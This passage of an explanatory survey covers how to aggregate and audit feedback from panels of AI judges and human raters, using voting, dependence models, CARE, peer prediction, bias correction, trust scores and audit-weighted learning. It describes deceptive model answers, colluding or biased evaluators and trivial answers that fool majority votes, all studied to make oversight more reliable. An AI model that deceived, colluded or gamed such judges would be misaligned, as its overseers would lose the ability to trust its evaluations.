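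More recent tests are mostly consistent with this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of several AI judges did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets. On 82 of 83 items where a model called Jev was confidently wrong, the median of three stronger AI judges gave the same wrong answer.

But a panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 votes, and the panel still outperformed every individual judge. The formula averages over all items, so it can hide where an extra opinion helps. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the benefit may be concentrated in the small share of items where the vote is close. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, the formula describes what happens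 when we average errors, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

### Can a method learn which errors are shared?

Kohli concluded that no weighting scheme could get a third independent vote from the panel. That may be true of weighting, but other methods can use the correlation between the panel's votes as evidence.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves this with an extreme case, which can be pictured as a large panel of judges checking comments for toxicity. On harmless comments, the judges split about evenly. On toxic ones, most of them vote together, but they are as likely to agree on "harmless" as on "toxic". Each judge is therefore no better than chance, and neither is the majority vote. But the size of the majority does identify the toxic comments, because the vote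 is lopsided only when a comment is toxic. In a second case, every judge beats chance, but a method that assumes the judges err independently still gets a fixed share of items wrong, however many judges are added.

One model includes a separate term for how strongly each pair of judges votes together, and it is fitted without any true labels. With six AI judges, it raised accuracy over a weighted majority vote from 0.82 to 0.90 on relevance, from 0.72 to 0.79 on toxicity and from 0.61 to 0.68 on summaries. These gains are useful, but you still can't tell from the votes alone which voting pattern belongs to toxic comments and which to harmless ones.

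*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and *confounders*, which are hidden influences that affect many judges at once, such as a shared taste for long answers. It first works out which judges' scores move together, and separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that influence the whole panel. By default, it treats the factor that explains the most shared variation as quality, and weights the judges by how strongly they respond to it.

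This default is the crucial assumption. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE's quality scores will measure length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives: choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly, or checking against a small set of answers that people have rated, which is a kind of audit. The theory also sets conditions for CARE's two versions. CARE-SVD needs hidden factors whose effects on the judges don't overlap too much, and CARE-Tensor needs three groups of judges that are independent of one another once we account for the hidden factors.

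In tests with 11 to 20 small AI judges, CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical scores. The largest reduction in error was 26.8%, compared with majority vote. On that dataset, plain averaging also did much better than majority vote, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than averaging's. CARE also resisted some crude attacks. When an answer consisted only of a semicolon, majority vote accepted it as correct 44% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did.

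On classifications and preferences, one of the two versions of CARE gave the best result on five of six datasets, but the choice of version mattered a lot. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences between Reddit replies, majority vote scored 0.626, CARE-Tensor 0.695 and CARE-SVD only 0.543. Zhao and colleagues intend CARE-Tensor for this kind of data, yet CARE-SVD won on two of the other five datasets. Dawid–Skene was just as uneven, beating majority vote by about ten points on one dataset and losing to it by 15 on two others. A developer without verified labels would have trouble telling which of these results to expect.

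### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

*Peer prediction* rewards an evaluator for giving information that helps to predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues used a puzzle to illustrate the intuition that better-informed people can predict what less-informed people will say, but not the other way round. Asked how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3, most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four.

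In their method, a separate model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, before and after it sees another's:

score = log P(other's answer, given this answer) − log P(other's answer)

If seeing an answer raises the estimated probability of another participant's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, it scores log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the probability falls to 0.1, it scores about −0.69. Qiu and colleagues prove that when everyone shares the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher score, but another may give the same score. For example, if every participant swapped "yes" and "no", and the predicting model's probabilities reflected the swap, their answers would predict one another equally well.

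Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer-prediction rewards. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than using the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

The method was much less reliable outside technical subjects. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The results also depend on which model makes the predictions. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing it by testing candidates on tasks with known answers, which requires a few verified labels even though the scoring doesn't.

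Qiu and colleagues also tested groups without an honest majority. When at least two of four participants were deceptive, one predicting model scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones. A much smaller predicting model still scored honest answers higher with two deceptive participants, but gave mixed results with three. They leave collusion as an open problem.

Evaluators can also coordinate without planning to. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay properly takes effort, but its length and grammatical mistakes are easy to see. If all the students grade by length, their grades will agree perfectly, and a scheme that rewards agreement can reward them more than if they had read carefully. The paper proves that a scheme can't guarantee the highest reward for honest,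 careful grading if it uses only the students' grades and is designed without knowledge of how their information is distributed.

They then compared two ways of using a teaching assistant's grades. One combined peer prediction with occasional checks by the assistant. The other ignored the peers. It rewarded students for agreeing with the assistant when their work was checked and gave them a flat reward otherwise. This simpler method needed fewer checks than the peer-prediction schemes they covered and gave a stronger guarantee of honesty.

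### Removing a bias without knowing the truth

Sometimes a developer already suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for long answers. The natural response is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons between answers can't supply that estimate. They use a standard model of a judge that compares two answers, with answer 1 shown first:

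P(judge prefers answer 1) = σ(θ₁ − θ₂ + c × (x₁ − x₂) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

Suppose a judge's comparisons show that it values an elaborate answer 1.5 units above a terse one. The elaborate answer could be 1.5 units better, or it could be 0.5 units better and the judge could have a bias of 1 unit in its favor. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, and we could shift value between quality and bias in this way for every answer at once without changing those predictions. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold added no evidence about the size of the bias.

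Feedback alone is enough to estimate κ, because the judge can see the same pair of answers in both orders. The effect of length can't be estimated this way, because each answer has only one length. Software that reports a score "debiased" for length therefore relies on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated.

When that assumption is true, the correction can help a lot. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which elaboration was unrelated to quality, and measured what share of the five best answers each judge found. For five cheap but competent judges, the correction raised that share by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made little difference to most of the stronger judges, which already found all five.

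On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, the same correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 0.52 to 0.43. People also gave longer summaries higher scores, so removing the judge's preference for length removed part of its ability to recognise quality.

Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this test never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. However, those trials came from only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6% of sets. The test was also conservative. When length was irrelevant to quality, it applied the correction in only 34% of trials with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with 40.

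The other solution needs no labels. The developer writes the same content at two lengths and has the judge compare the two versions. Since they are equal in quality, the judge's choice reflects its preference for length. This works only if the extra words add nothing, which the developer has to ensure when writing them.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it assumes | When it is enough | How it fails |
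|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or median | Most evaluators are right, or close to right, on each item | Many competent evaluators with different weaknesses | A shared bias passes straight through |
| Dawid–Skene | Errors are independent, accuracy is stable across items, and the average evaluator beats chance | A crowd with some experts and many guessers | It mistakes shared errors for skill, and can reverse every label under a hostile majority |
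| Models of dependence between judges | The model captures how judges err together, and we know which pattern goes with which label | Many items and stable patterns of agreement | Naming the patterns the wrong way round reverses the labels |
| CARE | Quality is the strongest influence that the judges share | Judges respond to quality more than to style | It measures a shared taste and calls it quality |
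| Peer prediction | Participants have similar prior beliefs and do not collude | Mostly honest participants and technical questions | Participants earn rewards by coordinating on a falsehood or a cheap cue |
| Subtracting a suspected bias | The suspected feature is unrelated to quality | Elaboration that adds no content | It removes real quality along with the bias |

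## How do audits become a trust score for each evaluator?

Methods that use only evaluators' feedback need some outside fact, such as whether most evaluators beat chance, and audits can supply it. The simplest way to use audits is to count each evaluator's mistakes on the audited items and assume that the evaluator is equally reliable on every item. This assumption is wrong for an evaluator who judges everyday facts well but drug doses poorly, but the methods that drop it build on the simpler ones.

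### Counting both kinds of mistake

An evaluator can reject a good output or approve a bad one, and we need to count these mistakes separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the evaluator approves, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate both by comparing an AI judge's verdicts with human labels:

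sensitivity = good outputs approved ÷ good outputs audited

specificity = bad outputs rejected ÷ bad outputs audited

An evaluator's overall rate of agreement with the audits can mislead when most outputs are good. Suppose a developer audits 200 outputs and finds that 180 are good. An evaluator that approves everything without looking agrees with 90% of the audits. A careful evaluator that is right about 85% of the good outputs and 85% of the bad ones agrees with only about 85%.

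| | Approves everything | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs approved | 180 of 180 | 153 of 180 |
| Bad outputs rejected | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Agreement with the audits | 90% | 85% |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

If the developer went by agreement, they would trust the evaluator who never looked at the outputs. The last row, which shows Youden's J, reverses that ranking. Statisticians have long used J to assess diagnostic tests. Here it equals the chance that the evaluator approves a good output minus the chance that it approves a bad one. J ranges from −1 for an evaluator who is always wrong to 1 for a perfect one.

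If a model earns a reward of 1 for each approval, J is the average difference in reward between a good output and a bad one. The evaluator who approves everything rewards both equally, so a model can't learn about quality from it. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about comparing models. If one model's outputs are good 90% of the time and another's 80%, the careful evaluator, whose J is 0.7, will approve 78% of the first model's outputs and 71% of the second's. The ten-point gap in quality becomes a seven-point gap in approvals, which is J times ten. The evaluator who approves everything will show no gap, because it approves 100% of both models' outputs.

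Agreement also changes with the mix of good and bad outputs. If only half of the audited outputs had been good, the evaluator that approves everything would have agreed with 50% of the audits instead of 90%, but its sensitivity and specificity would not have changed.

A developer shouldn't follow every verdict, even from an evaluator with a high J. The careful evaluator rejects 44 of the 200 outputs, and 27 of those are good, so discarding everything it rejects would remove more good outputs than bad ones. Its verdicts are still useful because they change the probability that an output is good, from 90% before any verdict to 98% after an approval or 61% after a rejection. After a few more rejections from evaluators who make different mistakes, the output would probably be bad.

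*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines a spammer as an annotator whose J is zero. This includes people who answer at random and people who always give the same answer. An annotator with a negative J is not a spammer by this definition. Someone with a J of −0.7 is as informative as someone with 0.7, as long as the developer knows to reverse the labels. The developer can usually learn this from a few audits.

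### Judges that approve almost everything

Some AI judges approve nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check AI-written comments on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They compared the verdicts with expert labels for comments written by six models. Labelling the comments from five of those models took about 200 hours. Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

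Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so overall agreement with the experts hid how often judges missed them. A judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that approved every comment (92.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity of the 14 judges (53.5%) and the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). These rates imply agreement of only about 82%, but they give a J of 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the judge with 25% specificity.

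The rates apply to a judge with a particular prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in an AI judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% and 83% of the answers on two sets of questions about videos, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points above the human consensus. When most were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus. A developer who changes a judge's prompt should therefore audit the judge again.

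Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of them, the judge with the highest J was also the one that ranked models most accurately, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest agreement. They also describe two real judges that checked 1,000 outputs, 83 of which were safety violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other outputs, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher agreement, 90% to 85%, but A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. Even with 1,000 labels, that 0.12 gap in J has a standard error of about 0.07 if we treat the judges' errors as independent. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 83 violations.

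### Allowing for small counts

This problem gets worse with fewer audits. If the developer in our example had audited 50 outputs instead of 200, only about five would have been bad. An evaluator who rejected all five would have an estimated specificity of 100%, but five outputs are far too few to justify that much confidence.

The usual remedy is to start from a *prior*, a description of what we believe before seeing any audits. For a proportion, the convenient choice is a Beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the evaluator is then right about a of the bad outputs and wrong about b of them, our belief about its specificity becomes Beta(1 + a, 1 + b), which has this average:

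estimated specificity = (a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 2)

The prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Five correct rejections out of five now give an estimate of 6/7, or 86%, with a 95% interval from 54% to nearly 100%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this prior for both of a judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues add the same success and failure when calculating confidence intervals.

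With the full 200 audits, the careful evaluator's sensitivity is 85%, with an interval from 79% to 89%. Its specificity is 82%, with a wider interval from 64% to 95% because that estimate is based on only 20 outputs. The prior has little effect on the comparison between evaluators. It lowers the careful evaluator's J from 0.70 to 0.66 and raises the J of the evaluator who approves everything from 0 to 0.04.

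The choice of starting distribution matters more with five bad outputs. Given the results of Jain and colleagues, a developer might expect an AI judge to be lenient and start from Beta(1, 3), with an average of 25%. The same five correct rejections would then give an estimated specificity of 67%.

### Changing the weights after each audit

Counting is easiest when all the audits are already in. During training they arrive one at a time, and evaluators often give scores instead of verdicts. Ghasemi and Crowley designed *Epistemic Source Alignment* (ESA) for this setting, in the earlier of their two papers. Each of M evaluators starts with a weight of 1/M. Every round then goes as follows:

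1. The agent acts, and every evaluator scores the action.
2. With probability p, an audit gives a trusted value z for the action. ESA multiplies each evaluator's weight by exp(−η × |score − z|) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. The agent receives the weighted average of the scores as its reward, whether or not there was an audit.

The number η sets how much an error changes the weights. The agent never receives z as a reward, so audits affect its training only by changing how much weight each evaluator gets.

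Suppose two evaluators are honest and eight are biased, η is 0.5, and the biased evaluators' scores are further from the truth by 0.4 on average. Each audit then multiplies the ratio of biased to honest weight by exp(−0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.82. With audits on 5% of rounds:

| Audits | Rounds, on average | Biased weight ÷ honest weight | Biased share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 80% |
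| 7 | 140 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 20 | 400 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 40 | 800 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The honest pair gains the upper hand after seven audits, even though it is outnumbered four to one.

The bound in the paper makes this look faster than it is. It states that the ratio after t time steps is at most:

(number biased ÷ number honest) × exp(−η × γ × t)

Here γ is the difference in average error, 0.4 in the example. The weights change only on audits, so t should be the number of audits, which is about p times the number of rounds. As printed, the formula gives a ratio of 0.07 after 20 rounds. At p = 5%, 20 rounds include one audit on average, which leaves the ratio at about 3.3. The chance of no audits in those rounds is 36%. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) handles this more carefully for a similar weighting rule. It gives each round its own probability of collecting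 the true label and works out how low that probability can go without weakening the usual guarantee.

The bound also requires every biased evaluator's average error on the audits to exceed every honest evaluator's by at least γ, a condition Ghasemi and Crowley call *informational dominance*. This condition can fail for the same reason that agreement can be misleading. In the example with 200 audits, the evaluator who approves everything makes 20 mistakes and the careful one makes 30. If approval scores 1 and rejection 0, ESA with η = 0.5 would give the careful evaluator exp(−5) times the other's weight, which is less than 1%.

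A developer could avoid this by counting each mistake on a bad output nine times, since good outputs are nine times as common as bad ones. The evaluator who approves everything would then have a total error of 180, and the careful one 54. The developer would also need a smaller η, because the larger errors would otherwise change the weights too much after a single audit.

### Simulations with 80% biased evaluators

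Ghasemi and Crowley tested ESA in three kinds of simulation. In one, an agent crosses a grid of 100 squares to reach a goal worth 20 points, while avoiding four lava squares that carry a penalty of 50. The biased evaluators, 80% of the total, give 10 points for a worthless "candy" square and score lava at −1. Agents trained on the mean or the median score headed for the candy square. With audits on 10% of steps, ESA learned to discount the biased evaluators and recovered the safe route to the goal.

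These lies were very easy to catch. A score of −1 for lava is wrong by 49 points, so with η = 0.5 a single audited step into lava divides a biased evaluator's weight by about 44 billion. The audits tested for lava but not for candy, so they exposed the lie about candy only because the same evaluators told both lies.

The test with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, involved more complicated control. The true reward was mainly for moving forward, but eight of the ten evaluators penalised speed, so an agent trained on the average score learned to stand still. With ESA, the robot hopped about as well as one trained on the true reward. Ghasemi and Crowley list the true reward itself as the audit signal in their settings, although they describe the audit as a simple check on whether the robot makes progress when it exerts itself. Auditing 10% of 50,000 steps would give about 5,000 exact readings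 of the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show that a simple check would have been enough.

The eight biased evaluators reported the exact negative of the robot's speed, so their scores were highly informative once reversed. ESA could not use this information because it can only reduce an evaluator's weight towards zero. A method that estimated the direction of the errors could have learned from all ten evaluators.

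The remaining tests used a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and learns how good each one is. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, with audits on 10% of them. With 80% of the evaluators biased, Dawid–Skene did no better than simple averaging. Its latent regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while ESA's grew more slowly than that. A system that imitated the majority earned a true reward of about 0.94, compared with 2.13 for ESA.

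Ghasemi and Crowley then varied the share of biased evaluators. When every evaluator was honest, ESA did slightly worse than the methods without audits. Dawid–Skene did very well with 20% biased, began to do worse at 40%, and failed at 60%, as expected when most evaluators are biased. ESA still worked when 80% were biased.

In these comparisons, ESA had about 500 audits and the other methods had none, so the results are better evidence about the value of audits than about this way of using them. If 500 audits were spread evenly, each action would get 50, which might have been enough to find the best action without any evaluators. The bandit tests did not include an agent that learned from the audits alone.

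When all the evaluators were biased, ESA did no better than simple averaging. Ghasemi and Crowley write that ESA correctly reduced every evaluator's weight to zero, but the weights can't all be zero, because the algorithm rescales them to add up to 1 after every audit. The weights show only which evaluators are better than the others. A developer who also calculated J for each evaluator could see that none of them deserved trust.

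In another test, biased evaluators could reduce their bias when they lost influence, and their bias fell almost to zero. The accompanying theorem guarantees less than this. If the audits have an average error of σ, an evaluator must keep its bias below 2σ to retain its influence. A bias just under that limit could still reverse the order of two actions with similar true rewards.

All of this gives each evaluator one weight for everything. In their later paper, Ghasemi and Crowley let the weight depend on context.

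### When raters have judged few audited items

Counting and ESA both need each evaluator to have judged a fair number of audited items. That is easy when ten evaluators each judge every answer. But if 1,000 raters each judge 20 of 1,000 items and the developer audits 50, the average rater will have judged only one audited item, far too few for a useful trust score.

Steinhardt and colleagues solve this by pooling the raters. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection, such as the top tenth, and can personally rate a few of them. Most raters may be unreliable, and the unreliable ones may collude. But the reliable raters must roughly agree about which items are best, so they form a large group with similar rankings. If at least a fifth of all raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The manager then only needs their own ratings to choose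 which group to believe.

Finding the groups is the hard part because two raters who each judged 20 of the 1,000 items have less than one item in common on average, so we can't compare them directly. The algorithm instead uses the whole matrix of ratings, which has a row for each rater, a column for each item, and most entries missing. From this it estimates a complete matrix that marks which items each rater would place at the top.

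Many matrices would fit the few ratings available. Reliable raters rank items similarly, so their rows should be nearly identical. The algorithm therefore narrows the choice by limiting the matrix's *nuclear norm*, a quantity that tends to be small when a few patterns account for most of the rows. It also limits how many items each row can mark. Without this limit, a spammer who gave top marks to half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave top marks to a tenth.

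The manager waits until the raters have finished before rating a random sample of items, so the unreliable raters can't adapt to the manager's ratings. The algorithm scores each row by adding up the manager's ratings of the items marked in that row. It averages the highest-scoring rows, taking as many as there are thought to be reliable raters, and uses a random procedure to turn the average into a list of items. If the list appears poor based on the manager's ratings, the algorithm draws another.

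Two assumptions carry most of the weight. Reliable raters must make independent errors, although the other raters can do anything at all. Reliable raters must also give higher ratings to better items on average. Let r be an item's true quality and a the average rating that a reliable rater would give it. Whenever item 1 is at least as good as item 2, we need:

r₁ − r₂ ≤ L × (a₁ − a₂) + ε₀

A rater can be harsh or lenient and still satisfy this condition. L measures how much the ratings understate real differences in quality, and ε₀ allows for small inconsistencies. When items are simply good or bad and ε₀ is zero, L is 1/J. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of raters who are right about such items 60% of the time, for whom L is 5. The careful evaluator, with a J of 0.70, has an L of about 1.4. For an evaluator who approves everything, J is zero and no value of L satisfies the condition.

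Let α be the share of reliable raters, β the share of items the manager wants, and ε the acceptable loss of quality. For equal numbers of raters and items, and reliable raters whose average ratings match the manager's, the work required is on the order of:

ratings from each rater: 1 ÷ (β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings from the manager: log(1 ÷ (αβε)) ÷ (β × ε²)

With this many ratings, the chosen items have a 99% probability of being at most ε worse on average than the true best. Neither amount grows with the size of the collection, so a manager could handle a million items with the same effort as a hundred thousand.

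The number of ratings required can be very large. Suppose half of the raters are reliable, the manager wants the best half of the items, and quality may fall short by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas require about 150 ratings from the manager and 10,000 from each rater. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, the manager wants the top tenth of the items, and quality may fall short by at most 0.1, the requirements rise to about 6,200 and 12.5 million. Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary. The manager's requirement is close to the minimum for any method, at least when α is no larger than β.

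Guaranteeing the same final quality takes more ratings when the raters are less accurate. In the general version of the result, the loss of quality can be as large as (L + 1) × ε + ε₀. When ε₀ is zero, this bound is 6ε for raters who are right 60% of the time and about 2.4ε for those who are right 85% of the time. Matching the guarantee with the weaker raters therefore requires a smaller ε, which takes about 37 times as many ratings from each of them and about six times as many from the manager.

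*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) uses audits to remove bad workers instead of choosing a good group. Suppose 20% of workers are good, and each of these is wrong about any given item at most 1% of the time. On average, at least 19.8% of all workers will then be right about any given item, so a wrong majority can't be larger than 80.2%. A larger majority must be right and needs no audit. If the majority is smaller, auditing the item removes at least 19.8% of the workers, whichever side is wrong. Repeating this takes a fixed number of audits, however many items there are to label.

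The guarantee requires the good workers' error rate to be below α/16, where α is the fraction of workers who are good. If a fifth of the workers are good, the limit is 1.25%. A panel of AI judges may have no judge that reliable. Kohli's nine judges sometimes all agreed on a wrong answer, and a rule that accepts large majorities without an audit would have accepted every such answer.

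## How can we learn where an evaluator is reliable?

An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between categories. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) examined an AI pipeline that reads clinical notes and records facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, substance use and safety. Human annotators had labeled 81 notes in 28 categories. The pipeline agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Chance can't explain a range that wide, because if the true rate were 88% in every category, a rate measured on 81 notes would usually fall within about seven points of it.

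This pipeline extracts facts and doesn't judge answers, but evaluators can be just as uneven. Ghasemi and Crowley describe an evaluator who is honest about arithmetic but agrees with the user about politics. Suppose it is right about 98% of arithmetic answers and 40% of political ones, and that 90% of the audited answers are arithmetic. Its overall trust score is 92%, so a method that weights votes by accuracy would multiply the odds that an answer is right by about 12 for each approval. The correct factor is 49 for arithmetic and about 0.67 for politics, where an approval is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

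A developer can estimate a separate trust score for each subject if they know the relevant subjects in advance and can audit enough items in each. But 50 audits spread over 28 categories average fewer than two per category. The alternative is to describe each item by its features and learn how reliability varies with them, so that auditing one item also helps estimate the evaluator's reliability on similar items.

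### An auditor that finds the weak categories

Zhou and colleagues tested an automated auditor that works this way. It had no access to the categories, so it turned each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and used these numbers to predict where the pipeline would be wrong. It updated its predictions after every annotation. If it predicted an accuracy below 83% for any part of the data, it chose the next item to annotate from the part with the lowest predicted accuracy. Otherwise, it searched the half of the data where accuracy might plausibly be lowest.

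The auditor learned to sample less accurate categories more often. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84, where −1 would mean that sampling frequency always rose as accuracy fell.

Concentrating matters because of what Zhou and colleagues wanted to test, namely whether the pipeline was at least 83% accurate in every group that made up 5% or more of the data. They treated the test as a series of bets. Suppose the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that a group's accuracy is only 60%. Each audit then changes the stake as follows:

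pipeline wrong: multiply by 0.40 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 2.35

pipeline right: multiply by 0.60 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.72

If the pipeline is at least 83% accurate in every group, these bets don't make money on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This holds no matter how the auditor picks items or when it stops. When the auditor samples from a group with 60% accuracy, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 20 audits. If it instead drew items at random from the whole dataset, where the pipeline is 88% accurate, the stake would shrink by about 17% per audit, and the auditor would probably miss the weak group.

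Finding a weak group may be enough for someone deciding whether to use a system. Training on the feedback requires more, because the developer has to decide how much to trust each judgment on each item.

### CESA-LinUCB, step by step

Ghasemi and Crowley's method for this is *CESA-LinUCB*. It extends LinUCB, a standard method for an agent that repeatedly sees a context, chooses an action and learns from the reward. It uses these quantities:

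- x is the context, a list of d numbers that describe the item.
- yₘ is the score that evaluator m gives to the chosen action.
- θₘ is a list of d numbers that represents where evaluator m is reliable.
- wₘ is evaluator m's trust score in this context, between 0 and 1.
- Aₐ and bₐ are running totals of the feedback on action a. Aₐ starts at λ times the identity matrix, where λ is a small positive number, and bₐ starts at zero.
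- β sets how strongly the agent favours actions it knows little about.
- z is the result of an audit, 1 if the action was good and 0 if it was bad.

Each round then has five steps:

1. The agent sees x and calculates each trust score, wₘ = σ(θₘ · x), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). This is a logistic model, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
2. For each action, the agent estimates the reward as x · Aₐ⁻¹bₐ and adds a bonus of β × √(x · Aₐ⁻¹x) for uncertainty. It chooses the action with the highest total.
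3. Every evaluator scores that action.
4. With probability p, an audit returns z. Each evaluator gets a label ℓₘ, which is 1 if its score was close to z and 0 if not. The agent then adds η × (ℓₘ − wₘ) × x to θₘ, where η sets the size of the change.
5. Whether or not there was an audit, the agent adds (Σ wₘ) × xxᵀ to Aₐ and (Σ wₘyₘ) × x to bₐ, for the action it chose.

The last step is a form of *ridge regression*, which fits a straight-line relationship between context and reward and keeps the estimates small when there is little data. Here each score counts in proportion to the trust score of the evaluator who gave it.

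Suppose the agent decides which of two language models should answer each question. Everyday questions have x = (1, 0) and drug questions have x = (0, 1). Each subject then has its own estimates, and for drug questions Aₐ reduces to a single number, which is λ plus all the trust behind the feedback so far. Let λ, β and η all equal 1. A drug question arrives, and the totals from earlier drug questions are:

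| | A | b | Estimated reward (b ÷ A) | Bonus (1 ÷ √A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.16 |

The agent chooses Model 2. It looks worse so far, but the agent has less evidence about it. Model 2 gives the wrong dose, three evaluators score the answer, and an audit returns z = 0:

| Evaluator | Trust before | Score | Close to z? | Trust after |
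|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.83 |
| Honest about everyday facts only | 0.50 | 0.9 | No | 0.38 |
| Approves everything | 0.30 | 1.0 | No | 0.24 |

The trust scores for everyday questions stay the same because the everyday feature was 0 in this round. For Model 2, A rises by 1.6 to 3.6 and b rises by 0.83 to 1.73, so its estimated reward goes up from 0.45 to 0.48, even though an audit has just shown that its answer was wrong. This happens because the last step uses the trust scores from the start of the round, and the audit result is not used in the reward estimate. The audit only helps from the next drug question onwards. That question will go to Model 1, since Model 2's bonus has fallen to 0.53 and its total to 1.01.

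The example also shows a weakness of the running totals, which weight each piece of feedback by the trust score it had when it arrived. If the agent trusted a dishonest evaluator for the first 500 rounds, the feedback from those rounds keeps its full weight even after the agent learns that the evaluator is dishonest. New feedback dilutes its effect but never removes it. A developer could avoid this by storing the feedback and recalculating the totals with the latest trust scores.

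The trust formula also needs a feature that always equals 1. Without it, an evaluator with a trust score of 0.9 in context x must have a score of 0.1 in the opposite context, −x, because σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u). If contexts are spread evenly around zero, no evaluator could then have a high trust score in every context, however honest it is.

### What the simulation tested

Ghasemi and Crowley ran CESA-LinUCB on the panel of ten artificial evaluators described earlier (two honest, three that reverse the true reward in half of the contexts and five that approve everything), with 20 features and five actions. CESA-LinUCB's latent regret levelled off near 100. Latent regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds for both ordinary LinUCB, which learned from the average score, and a version that used the median.

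The learned trust scores followed the intended pattern. The honest pair received most of the weight and the five approvers very little. The three half-truthful evaluators were in between, with weights that varied with the context.

The median did worse than the plain average, which Ghasemi and Crowley present as a confirmation of their theorem that feedback alone is not enough. But the theorem sets the same minimum regret for every method without audits and doesn't rank them. The scores themselves don't explain the result either. If we ignore noise and treat a reversed reward of 0.9 as 0.1, a good action and a bad one get these scores:

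| Contexts | True reward | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-truthful evaluators are honest | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Half-truthful evaluators are honest | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Half-truthful evaluators lie | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Half-truthful evaluators lie | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Where the three evaluators lie, the average gives the bad action a higher score than the good one, and the median gives both the same score. Based on these figures, the median should do at least as well as the average. It did worse, probably because of a detail of the simulation, such as the noise or the way a straight-line model fits scores from both halves at once.

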